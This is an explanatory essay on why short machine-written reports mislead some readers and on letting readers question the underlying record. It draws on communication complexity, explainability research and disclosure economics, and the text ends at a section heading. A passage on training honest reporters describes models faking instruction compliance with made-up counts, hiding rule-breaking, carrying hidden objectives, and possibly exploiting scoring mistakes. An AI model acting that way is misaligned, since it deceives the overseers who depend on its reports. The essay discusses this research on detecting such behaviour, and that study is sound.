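# Letting readers question a machine's full record instead of sending them one short report

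## Why a single short report depends on the reader's goals

Robots, software agents and language models produce far more data about their own work than any person can read. A household robot records images, sounds and the positions of its joints, and a language model computes long lists of numbers (activations) for every word it handles. The people who supervise these systems usually see only a summary. The underlying state is the full record or internal data behind that summary. The reporter is the system that writes the summary, and the reader is the person who receives it and has to make a decision. A one-shot report is a short message that the reporter writes before the reader has said anything.

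A short report leaves out nearly everything in the record. Whether an omission does harm depends on the reader's goal, meaning the decision or purpose that determines which facts matter to that reader. In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) dismissed the general-purpose summary of a text as an illusion and argued that what a summary should contain depends on the situation in which people will use it, its audience and its use. She distinguished "tied" situations, where the writer knows in advance who will read the summary and what for, from "floating" ones, where the writer does not. According to *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020), the field still paid little attention to purpose more than twenty years later.

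One proposed remedy is to let readers ask follow-up questions about the machine's underlying state instead of guessing their goals.

### One true sentence and two readers

Suppose inspection robots at a plant have tested 1,024 valves and recorded a pass or fail for each. Of these, 1,014 passed and 10 failed. The reporter sends one sentence: "99% of valves pass." The figure is about 99.02%, so the sentence is accurate to the nearest percent.

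Suppose a short report says that all but about ten of a plant's valves are sound. A manager setting the maintenance budget can use that report, because if the valves all cost about the same to repair, knowing which ten are faulty would not change the total. An operator at the plant is about to open a line that depends on valve 613, which is one of the ten. The operator reads the same report, concludes that the valve is sound and opens the line.

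This is a misleading omission because the reporter leaves out a fact, and true statements then give the reader a false belief that affects the decision. It resembles a human behavior called paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes as misleading someone with true statements. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, in which a person passively leaves out relevant information. The valve report combines a true statement with a missing fact, but it does not require any intent to deceive, since the reporter may have no information that the operator exists.

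A careful operator who reads the 99% figure would allow for the remaining 1%. With no other information, the operator should put the chance that valve 613 failed at 10 in 1,024. Opening the line is then the better choice if a failure is less than about 101 times as bad as a needless delay (1,014 divided by 10). If a failure is worse than that, the operator should hold the line. Every other operator at the plant has the same sentence to go on, so they should all make the same choice. If one line depends on each valve, they will either open ten lines that should stay shut or needlessly hold 1,014.

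"Valve 613 failed" would save the operator, but the manager could not tell from it whether the plant has one broken valve or five hundred. "99% of valves pass, but 613 failed" would serve both readers. The reporter could choose that wording only if it already had the information that someone was relying on valve 613 and not on one of the other nine failed valves.

The remaining option is to list all ten failed valves, and a sensible reporter would probably do so. The list works here because failures are rare and the record holds only passes and fails. With 300 failures, the list would no longer be short. An engineer also couldn't tell from the valve numbers alone whether the failed valves came from one supplier.

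Cleverer wording cannot make an incomplete report safe for every operator. If a sentence does not identify exactly which valves failed, it fits at least two different sets of failed valves. Those sets differ in at least one valve, and an operator who depends on that valve cannot tell from the sentence whether it passed. A report that is safe for every possible operator therefore has to include the whole list in some form. Anything shorter favours some readers over others, and favouring the right ones requires knowing who is reading.

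The designers also cannot simply add an automatic check for misleading omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested how well models that process both text and images detect news previews that mislead by leaving something out. General-purpose models tended to class previews as harmless and missed many subtle cases. Models with extra reasoning steps caught more but also flagged minor, benign inconsistencies. Checking the valve report automatically would be harder, because the same sentence is harmless for the manager and misleading for the operator.

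### Choosing words by the belief they produce

A more principled approach is to choose the words that bring the reader's beliefs as close as possible to the truth. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) developed this idea in *Translating Neuralese* for artificial agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors of numbers. Nobody speaks both this "neuralese" and English, so there were no paired translations to learn from. They instead treated two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's state.

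For each message, the method uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible state of the speaker, given the message and what the listener can already see. It does the same for each candidate English phrase, using records of people playing the same game. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It picks as the translation the phrase with the smallest divergence, averaged over the contexts in which the messages are likely to occur.

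Belief-based translation worked better than the alternatives tested, though not perfectly. In a game where two cars had to cross without seeing each other, a simulated human listener had to pick which of two states the speaking agent was in. The listener was right 57% of the time with belief-based translation and 50% with random translation. Two agents that shared the learned language reached 85%.

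Andreas and colleagues also gave an example in which the nearest belief leads to the wrong action. One language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and another can only distinguish shapes with few sides from shapes with many. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief about the shape, but the listener then has to guess which lever to pull. The false translation "few" would lead the listener to the right lever, but a translator could choose it only if it took the levers into account. The researchers still chose to translate by belief, because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

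The loss from this choice has a proven bound. In an idealised game with a single message and rewards between 0 and 1, if the average divergence is at most *D*, then a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2*D*) in expected reward.

That guarantee limits the average loss across listeners, but not the loss of any particular listener. Suppose 1,024 operators each depend on a different valve and get a reward of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. What they would believe about their own valves after reading the full record diverges by about 0.055 on average from what they would believe after reading "99% of valves pass", so the theorem allows an average loss of up to 0.33. In fact, all 1,024 operators open their lines and 10 of them are wrong, so the average loss is only about 0.01. The short report does fairly well by either figure, but the operator at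 valve 613 loses the full reward of 1.

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) later applied machine translation to agents' learned messages, again without paired examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues extended the translation idea to a language model's internal activations. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation close to the original, and the trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

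This is again an average, and the errors fall where the valve example suggests they would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually had the theme right even when particular claims were false. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the method, therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes rather than single claims. That suits a reader in the manager's position, but not the operator, who needs one particular claim to be right.

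More training does not reliably solve this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked how well the descriptions brought out facts an auditor might want, such as the period in which a passage of prose was written or the technique a model used on a mathematics problem. Performance on both rose over the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, while the reconstruction score kept improving. They suggest that the descriptions drop facts that help little with reconstruction in favor of facts that help more. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still wrongly describe what the activation does. In both cases, training scores a description on how well it can be used to rebuild the activation, but the human reader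 wants to use it for something else.

Penalising false statements is the obvious correction. When Bazzani and Mossing did so throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer errors, but mainly because they had become vaguer. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary system named the wrong universities, and the penalised one produced a description of an academic event in a "likely university setting". A reader who needed to know which university would have learned it from neither. (A shorter penalty phase at the end of training improved accuracy with much less of this effect.)

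### Three forms of drill-down access

Drill-down access lets readers ask follow-up questions and get answers drawn from the underlying state. Designers can provide it in quite different ways, which affect how much the reporter still has to guess.

The simplest way is to prepare layers of detail in advance. The operator might open "99% of valves pass" to see a table of results for each building, then open that to see the result for each valve. Because the layers are prepared in advance, anyone can check them against the record. But someone has to choose how to divide the material. If the layers are organized by building and the operator knows only the name of the line, the result for valve 613 is available but hard to find.

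Alternatively, a program can compute the answer from the state when the question arrives. If the operator enters "613", the program looks up that entry and returns "fail". Nobody has to foresee the question, and the answer is as reliable as the record and the program. This works only if the record contains the fact and the operator can put the question in a form the program accepts.

Finally, the reporter can write an answer itself. The operator types "Is it safe to open the line?" and a language model consults the record and writes a reply. The operator can ask almost any question this way, but each reply is another short message from the reporter. It can be false, or it can leave out a decisive fact just as the first report did.

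Real systems often mix these forms. In *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024) describe a mixed system they built for a humanoid robot. It arranges the robot's records as a tree, with images and sensor readings at the bottom and increasingly general summaries above them. When a user asks a question, a language model starts from the top summary, opens the branches that look relevant, runs code or inspects stored images if needed, and then writes the answer. The researchers built the tree without any particular question in mind, reasoning that a robot's designers cannot know what users will ask.

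In a test on 3.3 hours of recordings from the robot, one version of the system, running on a 2024 model, answered 10 of 30 questions fully correctly. The researchers traced the other 20 answers and found that 19 involved a failure to find the right part of the tree. Seven involved faults in the tree itself, including summaries as broad as "performed various actions". Stronger models would presumably search better, but each summary would still be a short report written before anyone has asked a question, and the model would still have to decide from its wording whether to look beneath it.

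A robot that runs for years cannot keep everything in its record. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) gave a later version of the system a way to delete old entries, and noted that what counts as relevant may differ greatly between users. Deletion roughly halved the share of questions that the system answered successfully in the first round. Users then in effect supplied their goals by complaining about missing details, and the system learned from these complaints which kinds of detail to keep. On the shorter simulated histories, this brought second-round performance close to that of a system that deleted nothing.

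With drill-down access, an operator who asks about valve 613 can get that one result instead of the whole list. But an operator who has never thought of valve 613 won't know to ask about it. The reporter may therefore still have to guess at the reader's goals when it arranges the layers, prunes the record and words its answers.

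## The case that questions can replace knowledge of the reader's goals

The operator's question about valve 613 gives the reporter the one fact it would otherwise have to guess, and it takes very few bits to send. Communication complexity, the branch of computer science that counts how many bits two parties must exchange to work something out together, shows how few are needed.

### The price of not knowing the question

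In the Index problem, one party holds a string of *n* bits. The other holds a number *i* between 1 and *n* and wants to know the *i*th bit. At the plant, the reporter holds 1,024 bits, one pass or fail for each valve, and the operator holds the number 613.

Suppose that only the reporter can send anything, and that the record has no pattern, so it could be any of 2¹⁰²⁴ strings of passes and fails. A message of 1,023 bits can take only 2¹⁰²³ forms, so at least two records must produce the same message, and some operator can get a wrong answer. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain that the sender doesn't know which bit the receiver wants and therefore has to send the entire input, which here is 1,024 bits.

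Tolerating some mistakes shortens the message less than one might expect. *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, by Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, proves that if the receiver must be able to recover any chosen bit of an *n*-bit record with probability *p*, an ordinary, non-quantum message needs at least (1 − H(*p*)) × *n* bits. Here H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event that has probability *p*.

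The proof assumes a random record, so the receiver starts with *n* bits of uncertainty. After reading the message, a receiver who can guess each bit correctly with probability *p* has at most H(*p*) bits of uncertainty left about each one. The message must have removed the rest, and a message can't remove more bits of uncertainty than it contains.

With a 10% error rate, H is about 0.469, so the message needs at least 0.531 × 1,024 bits, or about 544. Even a report that gives one operator in ten a wrong answer must be more than half as long as the full record. Ambainis and colleagues also described a code that comes close to this limit, using about 70 extra bits for a record of this size. It replaces the record with the nearest entry in an agreed codebook and shuffles the positions to spread the errors evenly across the valves. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025)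 includes a similar proof for an error rate of one in three. The limit at that rate is only about 84 bits, but few operators would open a line based on an answer with a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

If the operator can ask a question, 10 bits are enough to name any of the 1,024 valves, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the reporter can reply with one bit. The exchange takes 11 bits and the answer is exact. The advantage grows with the size of the record. For a record of about a billion bits, a question takes 30 bits and the answer still takes one. The reporter doesn't need to know what the line carries or why anyone wants to open it.

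These figures assume a record without a pattern, but the plant's record has a strong one because only 10 of its 1,024 valves failed. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 valves from 1,024, so if both sides know that exactly 10 failed, about 78 bits are enough to identify them all. That message is shorter than eight questions and their answers, and it would serve every operator at the plant. With 300 failures, the full list would take about 888 bits. How much a question saves therefore depends on how far the reporter can compress the state.

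The saving also depends on how many questions people ask. If all 1,024 operators ask about their own valves, the exchanges add up to 11,264 bits, which is 11 times the size of the record. A computer network can easily carry that much, since the full record is only 128 bytes. The reader's attention is more limited, and each operator has to read only one result.

### When one answer prompts the next question

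An engineer tracing a fault often needs to ask several questions, and cannot write the second before reading the answer to the first. Suppose the robots' record lists the most worn component in each valve, and the engineer has a separate list of which valve each reused component came from. The engineer asks about valve 613 and learns that its most worn component is a particular seal. The engineer's list shows that the seal came from valve 207, so the engineer asks about that valve next. Without the list, the reporter could not have identified valve 207 as relevant and volunteered the information.

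Computer scientists study such chains as the pointer-chasing (or pointer-jumping) problem. Two parties each hold a table that maps every number from 1 to *n* to a number in that range. They start from an agreed number, look it up in one table, look up the result in the other, and keep alternating for *k* steps. If they take turns announcing each result, they need *k* messages and about *k* log₂ *n* bits. The operator's single question is a chain of two steps. The engineer's chain has four (valve, seal, valve, seal), so it takes about 40 bits with tables of 1,024 entries.

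Removing even one message can greatly increase the communication needed. Papadimitriou and Sipser, who introduced the problem, showed that a single message for a two-step chain needs exponentially more communication than two messages. For longer chains, *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) combines earlier results with new ones to show that with fewer than *k* messages, the communication needed grows at least in proportion to *n*/*k*. This is a large increase when the chain is much shorter than the square root of *n*, which is 32 for the plant. The increase mostly disappears for longer chains, because following them step by step already takes a lot of communication.

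Fischer and colleagues also proved that extra rounds beyond *k* help little. Even with unlimited back-and-forth, the parties must exchange at least on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) bits, which is close to the number needed to simply follow the chain. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) lists uses of the problem in other fields, including proofs about the memory that algorithms need and about the limits of the transformer, the design behind most language models.

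These results all concern the worst case, and a clever reporter could exploit patterns in real records. Even so, the results suggest that allowing only one question loses much of the benefit. A prepared list of frequently asked questions has the same weakness, since nobody can prepare the engineer's second question without the engineer's list.

### From details on demand to dialogue

Interface designers reached a similar conclusion through practice. Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, summed up his advice for displaying large collections as "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He printed the line ten times, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it.

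At the plant, the operator would start with a map of all the valves, zoom in on one building, hide the valves on other lines and click a valve to see its result. Shneiderman expected people to open the details once they had narrowed a collection to a few dozen items. He observed that a single action rarely produces the result a user wants, and urged designers to keep a history of actions so users could retrace and refine their steps.

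This approach still requires the designer to anticipate how people will look for something. In Shneiderman's example, a map of the United States suits many people, but a foreigner looking for New Orleans without knowing where it is may do better with an alphabetical list. Anticipating how people will look for something is usually easier than anticipating why they want it, and a designer who is unsure can offer both the map and the list.

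Besides looking up results, readers ask why something happened, and a "why" question can have many true answers. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications to review research on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

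The foil, the alternative the asker has in mind, determines which answer is useful. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

The right answer to "Why did valve 613 fail?" depends on the comparison the engineer has in mind. An engineer who wonders why it failed when the valve beside it passed may need to hear that the two came from different suppliers. One who wonders why it failed this month after passing last month may need to hear that a seal wore out. Once the engineer states the comparison, the reporter can choose between these answers without information about the engineer's job.

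A foil also shortens the answer. Miller describes a program that classifies images of arthropods. To explain why it labelled an image a beetle instead of a spider, the program only needs to point out the six legs. A full explanation would have to cover every feature that makes something a beetle. Miller adds that by naming a foil, people implicitly point to the part of the system they do not understand. Someone writing a one-shot report has to guess which part that is.

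But people often leave the foil out. Treating "Why did it fail?" as "Why did it fail instead of not failing?" does not help, because a complete answer would still have to list every cause. Miller suggests asking the person for the foil where possible, and otherwise inferring it from what seems abnormal or even from gestures and eye movements. Some philosophers he cites deny that every "why" question has a foil. Someone who is merely curious may want the whole chain of causes.

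*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) instead has the system predict the decision-maker's reasoning and use that as the foil. This may be useful, but it again depends on a guess about the reader.

Weld and Bansal (2018) made the most direct case for drill-down access in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. An explanation of a complex model has to simplify it, so users have reason to worry that it hides something important. Weld and Bansal therefore proposed letting users ask follow-up questions until they are satisfied with their understanding. Users could change the foil, ask for more detail about one group of cases, ask which training examples most influenced a decision, or alter the input to see whether the output changes.

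They illustrated this with an imagined exchange about a program that tells dogs from fish. The program correctly labels a photograph as a fish and highlights the parts of the image that mattered. The user worries that the program is relying on the background and asks to see the most influential training images. Several of these show sea anemones, but the program also seems to recognise clownfish. The user then removes the background from the photograph and resubmits it. As in the engineer's search, each request depends on the previous answer.

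Weld and Bansal still considered knowledge of the reader useful. They wrote that an ideal explainer should model the user's background over many interactions, much as a teacher explains physics differently to students who know calculus. But they argued that even an accurate model would leave some of the user's concerns unanswered. They also warned that people who do not understand the terms in an explanation cannot ask meaningful "what if" questions about it.

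Some evidence suggests that professionals want this kind of access. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used tools that score how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. When asked what else they needed, 24 of the 26 said they wanted some form of dialogue, and one of the other two agreed when the interviewers suggested it. Twenty-four disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions.

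These are stated preferences from a small group, and the interviews did not test whether dialogue helps anyone understand a model or decide better. Twenty-four participants also wanted the system to state how accurate its explanations were, which suggests that access alone would not satisfy them. Seventeen wanted the system to choose which type of explanation to run, which would be convenient but would give the reporter back part of the decision about what matters.

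### Penalising answers instead of omissions

Questions could also make it easier to train an honest reporter. A developer who wants to penalise misleading omissions in one-shot reports has to know who will read each report.

Answers to questions are easier to score than reports. The developer picks a valve, asks whether it passed and compares the reply with the record. If the record shows that valve 613 failed, "Valve 613 passed" is false, and "Nearly all the valves in that building passed" is evasive because it omits the recorded result. The developer can penalise both replies without a model of the reader, although choosing the training questions may involve guessing what readers will want.

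*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose 100. To maximise its expected score under this rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 100/101 (about 99.01%) sure.

The valve example shows why the size of the penalty matters. A reporter that ignores the record and answers "pass" for every valve gets 1,014 right and 10 wrong, and scores 14 points. That is slightly better than always replying "I don't know", which scores 0, but far worse than looking up each result, which scores 1,024. If the penalty were raised to 1,000 points, the reporter that always answers "pass" would have a large negative score. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing who is asking, but someone still has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

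This rule also lets a reporter avoid losses by claiming ignorance. To discourage evasion, the developer would have to penalise "I don't know" whenever the record contains the answer, and only then. A developer who can read the record can tell whether it contains the answer.

Theory offers limited support for such penalties. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies how to train a capable agent to answer questions honestly. If developers reward true answers, the agent maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it believes is most likely to be true, even if that belief is wrong. Honesty may remain the best policy if the developers make random scoring mistakes, but if the agent learns what causes the mistakes, it may get more reward by exploiting them. Such mistakes are harder to rule out when the questions are about what a language model "believes", because developers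 have no log to check the answers against, as they do for questions about valves.

Nobody can train a reporter on every question readers will ask, so the proposal also needs honesty to carry over to new questions. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested training models to admit their factual mistakes. In each training example, a model gives either a true or a false answer to a high-school-level question that it can answer correctly. The user then asks something like "Is what you just told me true?", and the model learns to say truthfully whether it was. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained this way also became more likely to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests, although the training covered only factual mistakes. This is promising, but admitting a hidden objective is a much narrower task than answering any question about a large record.

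OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a related approach, an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, which OpenAI describes as "rewarded solely for honesty". Because the two outputs have separate rewards, the model has less incentive to write a confession that makes its answer look better than it is.

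The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that added made-up counts such as "(12)" to its sentences to look as if it had followed an instruction. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the required counts. In OpenAI's stress tests, models broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4% of cases. In one training run, the confessions became more accurate even as the main answers got better at fooling a weak judge.

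These results support scoring honesty separately from the main task. They provide less evidence about drill-down access, because a reader at the plant would want to choose the question, whereas OpenAI decided in advance that a confession would answer whether the model did what it was told.

### Three assumptions

Questions look so effective in the Index problem partly because the reader already knows what to ask. The receiver starts with the number *i*, just as the operator starts with the number 613, but someone who has never considered that a line might depend on a faulty valve has no number to send.

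It also assumes that the question settles what counts as a good answer. When a reader asks for the *i*th bit, the only correct reply is that bit. But "Is it safe to open the line?" doesn't settle what a good answer must include, because a reporter could describe valve 613 accurately and still leave out a leak further down the line.

Finally, it assumes that the answer comes from the underlying state. In the Index problem, the sender's reply is the bit itself, but a language model can write "valve 613 passed" without consulting the record, and the operator would see the same words as if it had.

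## The objection that readers cannot ask about what they do not know is missing

Readers who most need a fact are often the least able to ask for it.

Suppose the robots test each valve by closing it and measuring how much liquid gets through. A valve passes if the sensor detects no leak. The robots tested valves 1 to 512 with a sensor that could detect leaks as small as 1 millilitre a minute. Then the sensor broke, and a technician fitted a replacement that detects only leaks of 10 millilitres a minute or more. The log records the replacement, but the results table uses the same word, "pass", for both halves of the plant.

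An operator is about to open a line that depends on valve 800 and can tolerate a leak of at most 5 millilitres a minute. The operator asks whether valve 800 passed, when the robots tested it and whether any valve near it failed. The reporter correctly answers "yes", "this morning" and "no". But valve 800 leaks 8 millilitres a minute. The reporter would describe both sensors if asked, but the operator has no reason to ask about them.

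Suppose the record can answer 1,024 different questions, and only the one about the sensor would change the operator's decision. If the operator asks 20 different questions at random, the chance of including that one is about 2%. The operator would have to ask 512 to have an even chance. The operator can't narrow the list by asking "Is the question I need among the first 512?", because the reporter could answer only if it already had information about what mattered to the operator. With such answers, ten yes-or-no questions would be enough, since each would halve the list.

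Real operators draw on experience instead of asking at random. Someone who has had trouble with a sensor before may ask about sensors first, and if experience narrows the list to 100 questions, asking 20 of them gives a 20% chance of including the right one. Experience can also mislead. An operator who thinks only about valves could ask 200 questions about them and never reach the sensor.

### How much a person must know in order to ask

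The objection dates back at least to Plato's *Meno*, in which the character Meno argues that nobody can enquire into anything. He reasons that people who already know something have no need to enquire about it, and people who do not know it cannot enquire because they do not know what they are looking for. *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning* (Petrie, 1981) treats this argument as the basic problem for any theory of education.

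Meno's argument is too strong as a general claim, because people can know enough to ask a question without knowing its answer. The operator in the Index problem knows that valve 613 exists and either passed or failed, and only needs to find out which. The argument is stronger in the case of the operator at valve 800, who does not know there is anything to find out about the sensor.

Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, tested how background knowledge affects the number of questions people ask. They had noticed that at a programming seminar intended for beginners, the beginners asked very few questions, while the experts asked so many that they came to dominate the discussion. They predicted that people would ask the most questions about material that was new to them but not far beyond what they knew.

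In one experiment, 60 students who knew little or nothing about computers were split into two groups, and one group trained for 25 to 50 minutes on a simple text editor. All the students then learned a different editor from a manual, reading one or two sentences at a time and saying their questions aloud. Half of each group used an easy manual and half used a hard one. With the easy manual, the untrained students asked about 15.1 concepts on average and the trained students about 5.9. With the hard manual, the trained students asked about more concepts than the untrained students, 15.3 compared with 12.5.

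Norman later wrote that the idea and the work were Miyake's, and that anyone who has read the full title (which continues "to know what is not known") need not read the paper. The results are less clear-cut than the title suggests. Novices with the hard manual still asked about a dozen concepts each, and much of the reversal arises because trained students had little to ask about the easy manual. On the hard manual, the gap between the two groups was small compared with the differences between individual students. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how many questions each student had asked about an unfamiliar board game.

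The experimenter also never answered the questions, so that every student would have the same information. The study therefore can't show whether answers would have helped the novices ask better questions, as supporters of drill-down access would expect. And it counted questions without checking whether they were the ones that mattered. It supports a modest version of the objection, that people ask less about material far beyond their knowledge, but doesn't show how quickly a dialogue would help them catch up.

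Designers of search systems met a related difficulty. Belkin (1980) proposed that people search because they recognise an "anomalous state of knowledge", meaning they can tell that they don't know enough to solve a problem but usually can't specify what would fill the gap. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) used this idea to criticise systems that look for the document most similar to the user's request. They argued that there is little reason to expect the two to resemble each other, because a document sets out what its author knows while a request comes from something the user does not know.

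They interviewed 35 people about the problems behind their searches and judged that matching documents to a request would suit only two of them. They still wanted systems to take questions and to interact more with users, because each exchange is likely to change how the user sees the problem. But they also suggested representing the gap in the user's knowledge in terms of the user's larger intentions and goals, without asking the user to specify what is missing. This would again require a model of the reader, which drill-down access was supposed to make unnecessary.

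Belkin's searchers notice that something is missing, but *The Initial Exploration Problem in Knowledge Graph Exploration* (McNamara, Hederman and O'Sullivan, 2026) describes people who have not reached that point. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as a person and the place where that person lived. One of the paper's examples, which helps historians reconstruct Irish records that burned in 1922, contains 2.9 million links. A curious visitor to such a collection often has no particular gap in mind and does not know where to begin.

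McNamara and colleagues divide the visitor's difficulty into three parts. "Query incapacity" means the visitor cannot write a question in the database's formal language. "Ontology opacity" means the visitor cannot see how the designers have organised the data. "Scope uncertainty", which they consider the main obstacle at the start, means the visitor does not know what the data contains and so cannot tell which questions it could answer. A system that accepts ordinary English removes the need to learn the formal language, but the visitor still has to think of something to ask.

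The same distinction applies to the forms of drill-down access. A reporter that accepts typed questions lets the operator ask about the sensor in any words, but it does not show the operator that the record includes a log of equipment changes, or that an entry in this log could change what "pass" means.

McNamara and colleagues' analysis is conceptual and includes no user data, so it can't show how common these difficulties are or how long they last. A visitor may also learn what a collection contains within a few minutes of using it. But the operator at the plant could use the system every day without learning about the sensor, because every question gets a satisfactory answer.

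### Uncertainty and unawareness

Economists distinguish between being uncertain and being unaware. An operator who is uncertain whether someone has replaced the sensor gives that possibility some probability, while an unaware operator has never considered it and so cannot give it one.

An uncertain operator can work out whether a question is worth asking, but an unaware operator can't. Suppose that asking takes one minute and that opening the line by mistake wastes 1,000 minutes. The uncertain operator should ask about the sensor if there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that doing so would prevent the mistake.

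Unawareness also differs from giving something a probability of zero. An operator who is certain that nobody changed the sensor has a belief that could be wrong, whereas an unaware operator has no belief about it. Asking an operator "Could someone have changed the sensor?" ends any unawareness by raising the possibility. The people who run a drill-down system can't detect unawareness from a list of past questions either, since readers who never considered the sensor and readers who considered it but didn't care would both have asked nothing about it.

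Unawareness is surprisingly hard to represent mathematically. The usual models list every possible state of the world and represent knowledge by the states a person has not ruled out. In 1998 the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that such models leave no room for unawareness if it has three plausible properties:

- A person who is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.
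- Nobody knows of a specific thing that they are unaware of it.
- A person who is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

To prove this, suppose the operator is unaware of the sensor change. By the third property, the operator is also unaware of being unaware of it. The first property then implies that the operator does not know that they do not know about this unawareness. But by the second property, nobody ever knows about such unawareness, so "the operator does not know about this unawareness" is true in every possible state. In the usual models, a person knows everything that is true in every state, so the operator does know that they do not know about it, which is a contradiction.

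One solution is to model the same situation at several levels of detail. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) uses games in which each player can reason within a smaller version that leaves out whatever the player has not considered. At the plant, the full model has four possibilities for valve 800: pass or fail, with the old sensor or the new one. The operator's model has only pass and fail. The answer "pass" settles everything in that model, so the operator reasonably stops asking.

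### Why silence usually gives bad news away

A sceptical reader might be able to infer what a report leaves out. If the reporter could have reported good news and did not, the reader can assume that the news is bad. Grossman and Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981 for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. The argument implies that a seller who cannot lie will reveal everything, including bad news.

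*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) gives a small example in which a product has a quality of either 2 or 3 and may have an extra feature. The feature makes a product of quality 3 more useful and a product of quality 2 less useful. The seller gets $4 per unit and may make vague claims but not false ones. The buyer chooses how many units to buy.

| The product | Units a fully informed buyer wants | Units wanted if the buyer knows the quality but is unaware of the feature |
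|---|---:|---:|
| Quality 2, with the feature | 1 | 2 |
| Quality 2, without the feature | 2 | 2 |
| Quality 3, without the feature | 3 | 3 |
| Quality 3, with the feature | 4 | 3 |

Suppose first that the buyer is aware of both the quality and the feature. A seller with the best product, quality 3 with the feature, reveals everything, because a buyer who knows this will buy four units. The buyer can work this out and so concludes that a seller who stays vague does not have the best product.

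A seller of quality 3 without the feature can now expect to sell at most three units. Staying vague would group this product with the two worse ones, so this seller also reveals everything. The buyer can then rule out quality 3 whenever a seller is vague. By the same reasoning, a seller of quality 2 without the feature reveals everything and sells two units. Only quality 2 with the feature is left, so a seller who stays vague sells one unit, just as if the buyer had heard the bad news. Economists call this unravelling.

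The reasoning would also work for the original valve results. The operator could adopt the rule "I will treat any valve as failed unless the reporter tells me that it passed." An honest reporter that wanted the line open would then have to report every pass, and its silence about valve 613 would be enough to keep the line shut. The operator needs no information about how the reporter chooses what to include. (Whether people actually read silence this way is a question for experiments, which a later section covers.)

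A buyer who has never heard of the feature can still infer quality from a seller's silence about quality. But this buyer can't infer anything from silence about the feature, because the buyer isn't waiting to hear about it. A seller of quality 2 with the feature keeps quiet about it and sells two units instead of one, which earns the seller an extra $4 and lowers the buyer's payoff from 14 to 8. A seller of quality 3 with the feature mentions it, because this raises sales from three units to four. The buyer therefore hears about the feature only when it is a reason to buy more.

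Heifetz and colleagues used a precise account of how cautious players reason about each other to show that players reach full disclosure when they are all aware of everything, but that full disclosure can fail when one of them is unaware. In a first laboratory test, Li and Schipper found less unravelling when buyers were unaware, although the difference was marginally significant.

If a machine reporter has nothing to sell and its designers want it to help, it has no motive to hide bad news, but the operator still has no way to notice that something is missing. The operator at valve 800 hears nothing about the sensor and infers nothing from the silence, whether the reporter hid the change, classified it as unimportant or was never set up to mention it.

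An operator who instead strictly followed the rule that anything unmentioned might be bad would never open a line, because no report can mention everything. Unravelling works because a seller can remove a particular suspicion by disclosing a particular fact, and general suspicion gives the reporter no such fact to disclose.

### The burden of asking in *Montgomery*

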